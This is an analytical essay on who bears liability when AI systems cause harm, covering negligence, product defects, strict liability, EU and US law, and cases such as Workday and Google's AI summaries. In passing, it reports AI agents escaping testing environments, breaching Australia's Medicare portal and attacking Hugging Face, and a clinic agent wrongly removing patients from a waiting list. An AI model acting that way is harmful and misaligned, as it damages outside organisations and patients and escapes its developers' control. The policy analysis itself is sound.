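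The arrangement can also fail when every part is in place. In early 2012 an investment unit of JPMorgan Chase that was exceeding its risk limits adopted a new model, which roughly halved its estimated risk. The bank's independent reviewers had approved the model. According to the bank's own report the following year, the modeller had never built this kind of model before and had too little support, and the reviewers may have hurried because the unit was pressing them. Staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as the modeller had intended. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the intended calculation gave a change of 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 20%. The unit lost more than $6 billion on its trades that year, for many reasons besides the model.

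The reviewers in that case were independent and had expertise, but they seem to have lacked influence. A hospital's validator would face the same difficulty if the chief executive had already announced the new tool to the press. The validator therefore needs the power to block a model, and a senior person outside the project to go to if someone pressures them.

### Paperwork, small firms and volunteers

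Critics complain that duties like these produce documents rather than safety. The JPMorgan case gives them some support, as does advice published by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. The advice describes teams that spend weeks debating whether their organisation is a provider or a deployer, then stop without gathering evidence of how anyone uses or monitors the system. Regulators can make it harder to comply only on paper by checking results as well as files. An inspector could ask a nurse on a quiet ward roughly how many warnings turn out to be true. If the nurse can't say, the hospital's training has failed, even if its records are complete.

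Small firms have a more serious complaint, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If assessing a warning tool costs €200,000, a company with 400 hospital customers can recover that by charging each one €500, but a company with ten has to charge each one €20,000. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real", since they mainly give more time.

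The original act already let small firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which assessors must accept, and a quality system proportionate to their size. The amendments mainly extend this kind of help to companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized. None of this lowers the level of protection a firm must provide. This is right, because a patient is in no less danger when the company that made the alarm is small. Governments could cut costs further without weakening the requirements, for example by paying for shared test data so that small companies do not each have to collect their own.

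Open-source contributors have the best case for an exemption. A volunteer who publishes a free library for processing heart-rate data has no customers, earns nothing from it and does not know that a company has built it into a hospital alarm. The act requires a company that sells a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help it needs, but exempts those who publish free, open-source tools. The company must therefore check the library itself or choose another one. This seems fair, because the company earns money from the alarm and knows what it is for.

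The exception for free tools rightly excludes general-purpose models, because some of the companies that publish them under free licences are among the largest in the world, not volunteers. The duties of a student who adapts one of these models over a weekend and posts the result are harder to settle. Requiring a full assessment would be absurd, and the student will almost certainly fall below the one-third threshold. But the student can write two lines saying what they changed and what they did not test, which would help a company that later finds the model.

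## Liability: which organisation pays, and on what grounds

A regulator can fine a company for breaching the AI Act, but the dead patient's family receives none of the money. To get compensation, the family has to bring its own claim and persuade a court that a particular organisation should pay. It may win even if nobody broke a specific rule, and it may lose even if a company did, because the breach may not have caused the death.

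### Three grounds for a claim

**Negligence** is carelessness that harms someone the careless party had a duty to protect. A hospital owes its patients such a duty. The family's main difficulty is getting evidence, because the hospital holds the minutes recording why its managers cancelled the trial, and the software company holds the test results.

A claim for a **product defect** is against the maker and concerns flaws in the product rather than anyone's conduct. American courts recognise three kinds of defect: one copy differs from the intended design, the design itself is unsafe when a reasonable alternative was available, or the instructions leave out a danger. The family would struggle to show that the warning tool's design was defective, because the stricter setting would have missed two more of every 20 deteriorating patients. The family has a better claim about the instructions,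 which did not include the table of expected false warnings. But showing that a company should have included a warning is very close to showing that it was careless to leave it out, so the first two grounds overlap.

**Strict liability** requires no proof that anyone was careless. Product claims are officially one form of it. A purer form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, where the victim only has to show that the activity caused the harm. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that this rule could cover AI that escapes from a testing environment. The rule goes back to an English case of 1868, in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The court held that anyone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the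 damage if it does.

An American court would normally ask whether the activity remains very dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is not in common use. The hospital tool meets neither condition, because a trial makes it much safer and many hospitals use similar tools. A company's testing of agents that can break into computers might well meet both.

The table shows how the three grounds apply to the original hospital case and to the careful version, in which the company published its figures, the hospital ran its trial, and a patient the tool missed still died. "Strict liability" here means the rule for dangerous activities.

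| Ground | What the family must prove | Original case | Careful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the death | A good claim against the hospital and a reasonable one against the company | Fails, because nobody was careless |
| Product defect | A defect that caused the death | A reasonable claim about the company's instructions | Probably fails, because the company disclosed the tool's limits |
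| Strict liability | That an activity covered by the rule caused the death | Probably fails, because the rule does not cover tools like this | Probably fails for the same reason, but would succeed if lawmakers extended the rule |

### How much care is enough

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. The judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. He suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. In its modern form, the *Hand formula* treats leaving out a precaution as careless if:

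*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how far it would have reduced the chance of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose the second hospital's trial would have cost $50,000 and cut the chance of a $5 million loss from 3% to 1%. The trial would have been worth 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000, which is twice its cost, so cancelling it was careless. Extending the trial by five months might have cost another $250,000 and lowered the chance from 1% to 0.5%. That would have been worth only $25,000, so the hospital could reasonably have stopped after the first month. The software company has even less excuse for leaving out the table of false warnings. If the table would have cost $1,000 of a modeller's time, it was worth including even if it cut the chance of the loss by only 0.1 percentage points, a reduction worth $5,000.

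These figures are invented, and a real hospital would rarely know its own so precisely. American judges seldom give the formula to juries, and usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula is mainly useful for making people say which precaution they think was missing and why it would have been worth the money.

The result also depends on the value placed on a life. The US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety measures. At $13 million, the hospital's trial would be worth $260,000. Courts often base compensation partly on lost earnings, so a hospital that considers only what it might have to pay could take too little care of retired people.

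A hospital may also expect most families not to sue. If only one in four would bring a successful claim, the trial saves the hospital an average of $25,000, which is less than the trial costs. The trial is still worth $100,000 to patients and the hospital together. Liability therefore encourages enough care only if victims can find out what happened and afford to sue.

### Why modellers are rarely sued

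Employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. Under this rule, called *vicarious liability*, the employer pays even if it chose and supervised the employee well. So if the modeller carelessly left the table out of the instructions, the family can claim from the software company.

In most common-law countries the family could also sue the modeller, but it has little reason to. The modeller is unlikely to have $5 million, while the company may have insurance. The family would also have to identify the modeller and establish that the modeller owed the patient a duty. If it sues the company, it may not have to identify which employee was careless, as long as it can show that one of them was. Vicarious liability therefore solves much of the problem of many hands when deciding who pays, but it does not settle who deserves blame.

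An employer could in principle try to recover the money from the employee. In a 1957 English case, a lorry driver had carelessly run over his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then successfully sued the driver. The result was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. California law generally requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs.

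Freelance modellers have much less protection, because clients usually aren't liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. A consultant who chooses a hospital's warning setting may be the obvious person to sue, and should have insurance. An employer may also not be liable for an employee who deliberately sabotages a model. Criminal liability is separate, and an engineer sentenced to prison must serve the sentence personally.

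Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that a company should answer for an AI agent as it does for an employee. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for a discount its chatbot had promised, because the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal sided with the passenger. Schneier points out that letting companies avoid liability for their chatbots' mistakes would reward them for replacing human staff, whose mistakes they have to pay for.

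This approach works well for the invented clinic whose agent removed 40 patients from a waiting list. A court can ask whether a human clerk would have been careless to do the same, and hold the clinic liable if so. The approach is harder to apply when no clerk could have done what the agent did, such as searching 100,000 records in an hour. It also makes only the organisation that deployed the agent liable, but the patient may want to sue the developer, and the clinic may want the developer to pay part of the compensation.

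### What contracts can shift

Companies along the supply chain often settle that last question in advance by contract. The contract may limit how much a supplier has to pay, or include an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses. These terms bind the companies that agreed to them, but normally don't affect an injured outsider's rights.

Suppose a court awards the patient's family $5 million and finds the hospital 60% at fault and the software company 40%. In some places the family can collect the whole sum from either of them. If it collects from the hospital, the hospital would ordinarily ask the company for $2 million. But if their contract limits the company's liability to one year's fees of $60,000, the hospital bears $4.94 million. The family is no worse off, but the company has lost most of its financial reason to write better instructions.

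Elsewhere the family can collect only each defendant's own share. If the software company has gone bankrupt, the family loses $2 million.

Companies can fairly divide a risk between them if both understand it. A hospital might accept a limit on the provider's liability in return for a lower price and spend the savings on a trial. A fair arrangement is less likely when a small company has to accept a large provider's standard terms, or when the provider doesn't disclose a weakness it knows about. Contracts can also shift risk back towards the developer. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to cover many business customers against copyright claims over its AI assistants' output.

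The law sets some limits on how far organisations can exclude their liability. In England a business cannot use a contract or notice to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, though it is hard to predict when. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, has a part on "unconscionable liability limitations", according to the table of contents on congress.wiki.

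### European law after 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs products already on the market, and people have disputed whether it covers software.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The victim still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the new rules make this easier:

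- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- A court can presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

These rules would greatly help the family if the second hospital bought its tool after the deadline. The family could see the company's test results without first proving carelessness. The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical products do not apply until August 2028, so for now the family would have to show a breach of medical device rules instead.

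The company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although EU countries may remove this defence for some products. The defence would not help the software company, because its modeller could have calculated the false warnings in minutes. The company also cannot use its contract to limit its liability to the injured person, because the directive forbids such terms. If the defect came from another company's model built into the tool, the family could claim from that company as well.

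The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. Someone wrongly refused a loan because of a bank's model therefore cannot claim under it. Only individuals can claim, not businesses. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who claim that someone's carelessness with an AI system harmed them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

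Attacks by AI agents have revived the idea. Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Uuk said that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, had pointed to gaps in the law that leave people and businesses exposed when companies run dangerous experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

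The AI Act may be enough to punish a careless test, but punishment does not compensate the victims. If an escaped agent damages a European company's servers, the company cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can. Even an individual's claim might fail if the developer had never put the agent on the market. Both would then have to rely on national negligence law, which usually gives claimants less help in obtaining evidence than the directive does.

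### American law and the proposals in Congress

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. Victims mostly rely on state law, and courts are still working out whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

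People are filing more claims. Desai mentions an October 2026 lawsuit in which Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication, and that this led to her death.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The law firm Hooper Lundy (2025) notes that the bill would cover AI in health care, so it could apply to the hospital tool. The bill has separate sections for developers and deployers.

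Congress returned to the subject a year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in mid-September 2026 senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the same draft would override state AI laws. That could leave some victims worse off unless the final wording preserved ordinary claims under state law.

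At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley said that if an AI product causes serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes other Republicans as more worried about falling behind China. The next day Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal law against hacking. (Reports differ on whether they had formally introduced it.) According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill has a different test for each side:

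- An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable for knowingly and recklessly causing damage by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

Both could face criminal as well as civil penalties. The developer's test is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low threshold for a crime but easier to defend as a reason to make a company pay.

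Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, said hacking laws may fail against AI companies because prosecutors have to prove intent. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks, with strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. On 7 October the House Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

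Neither the hacking bill nor Ohm's suggestion would help the family in the hospital case, because the case involved no hacking. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Google, Workday and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries it puts above search results. Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", as Schneier reports. Google can't say that somebody else wrote the false statements, as it could if it had merely linked to them, because its own model composes the summaries.

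The ruling may not survive an appeal. If it does, Schneier thinks it could be devastating for the feature, because tests found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries. At that rate, Schneier calculates, Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, but this assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower. Most of the errors are harmless, but a Canadian musician, Ashley MacIsaac, has sued Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. The case was still pending when Schneier wrote in June.

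Google both developed and deployed the model, so the German court did not have to divide liability between a developer and a deployer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, these are different companies. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

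Workday argued that it was not the employer and made no hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the claim to proceed. She reasoned that if employers had handed the job of rejecting candidates to Workday's software, Workday could be liable as their agent under discrimination law. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue the age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies discriminating, and neither ruling decided whether it did.

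If Mobley's argument succeeds, a developer will find it harder to argue that only its customers made the decisions. This seems fair where the software rejects people without anyone reviewing their applications. It would be less fair if the software only sorted applications by date and an employer chose to read the first 50. Suing the developer is also more practical for applicants, who would otherwise have to bring separate claims against dozens of employers and may not know which of them relied on the software.

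OpenAI was both developer and deployer when its agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

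Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, reports an investigation that found around 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed. Slabe wants a new corporate offence for preventable harm.

OpenAI is clearly the organisation that should pay in the Medicare case, since it controlled the agent and stood to gain from running it, but it is much harder to say what it should pay for. Negligence claims normally require actual damage, and if the breach caused no loss, a court might award very little. A product liability claim is also a poor fit, because OpenAI had not sold the agent to anyone. The 1868 rule about things that escape fits better, but it also compensates only for damage. A regulator's fine would do more to discourage dangerous tests that happen to cause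 no damage.

### Who should bear the cost

When a developer, a deployer and a user could each have helped prevent a harm, lawmakers have to decide which of them should bear most of the responsibility. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, similarly argue that lawmakers will do better the more precisely they identify the organisation best placed to prevent a given harm.

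In the hospital case this points to both organisations, because the company was best placed to write the table and the hospital to run the trial. If the law made one of them pay for every death regardless of what the other did, the other would have less reason to do its part. Negligence law gives both a reason to act because a court can divide the loss between them. A strict liability rule can do this too if it reduces the company's share when the hospital was careless.

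Users should be liable when they do harm on purpose, as when somebody uses a language model to defraud pensioners, but fraudsters rarely have money left when their victims find them. Small companies may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A medical software company with only $1 million cannot lose more than that, however many patients die. A $50,000 test that cuts the chance of a $5 million loss by two percentage points is then worth $100,000 to society but only $20,000 to the company, so the company may skip it. Compulsory insurance, which most countries require of drivers, would solve much of this problem.

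A developer that sells to many hospitals can usually spread losses more easily than a single hospital can. If it has 200 hospital customers and expects to pay one $5 million claim a year, it can cover the claim by charging each hospital an extra $25,000 a year. The tool's price then reflects more of the harm it causes, and hospitals may prefer a competitor's safer tool.

But insurers worry about many customers suffering the same failure at once. Suppose each of the 200 hospitals has a 2% chance of a $5 million loss in any year. If the losses are unrelated, an insurer can expect about four a year, costing $20 million. Premiums of $25 million would cover them in most years. If one bad software update would cause all the losses together, the average is still $20 million, but the insurer has a 2% chance of owing $1 billion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American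 insurers, introduced terms that let insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary liability cover, so a company's general policy may not pay for harm from it.

Critics of wider liability think it will deprive people of useful products. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that unclear liability rules could make language models much less useful, for example because developers might make them refuse to discuss sensitive subjects. They cite Peter Goettler of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who argues that too much regulation could eliminate AI's benefits.

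The objection is strongest against strict liability. Imagine a warning tool that saves 20 patients a year, contributes to one death even though everyone was careful, and earns its maker $2 million. If the maker has to pay $5 million for the death but receives nothing extra for the 20 lives, it will withdraw the tool. Under negligence the maker would not have to pay, but the family would get nothing. In the 1980s the United States addressed this problem for vaccines with a small tax on each dose. The tax finances a fund that compensates people injured by certain vaccines, without proof that anyone was careless. A similar levy on hospital AI could help the family in the careful version of the case. But the fund would give companies no reason to take care, so they should still be liable for carelessness.

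The objection is much weaker against negligence, which does not penalise a developer that takes worthwhile precautions. The prospect of lawsuits does not make regulation unnecessary, however. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability but complains that some technology investors now use it as an argument against any regulation. Marcus is right to object, because compensation cannot bring back the dead, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before most victims received anything.

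Open release is the hardest case for any rule that makes developers pay, because a company that gives its weights away cannot charge users for the risk or close their accounts. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from three Harvard researchers to classify AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone owns them. Under this scheme, New York City's business advice chatbot, which told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, is like a small dog whose owner pays for the harm it does. A hospital system that ranks emergency patients is like a dangerous dog. A harmless open model that thousands of people have copied is like a fox, which people mostly put up with, and the model's creator would be liable only for malice or extreme carelessness.

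The comparison with dangerous dogs helps to decide when somebody must answer for harm, but it is less useful for choosing between several possible owners. A hospital and its supplier could each claim that the other owns the AI system. The comparison may also be too lenient towards the makers of open models. A large company that publishes powerful weights without any testing could argue that it was careless, but not extremely careless. Ordinary negligence would be a better standard for that company, since a court could ask which tests were worth their cost before the release. Strict liability for everything that strangers later do with the weights would go too far, because only developers with money to lose would stop publishing.
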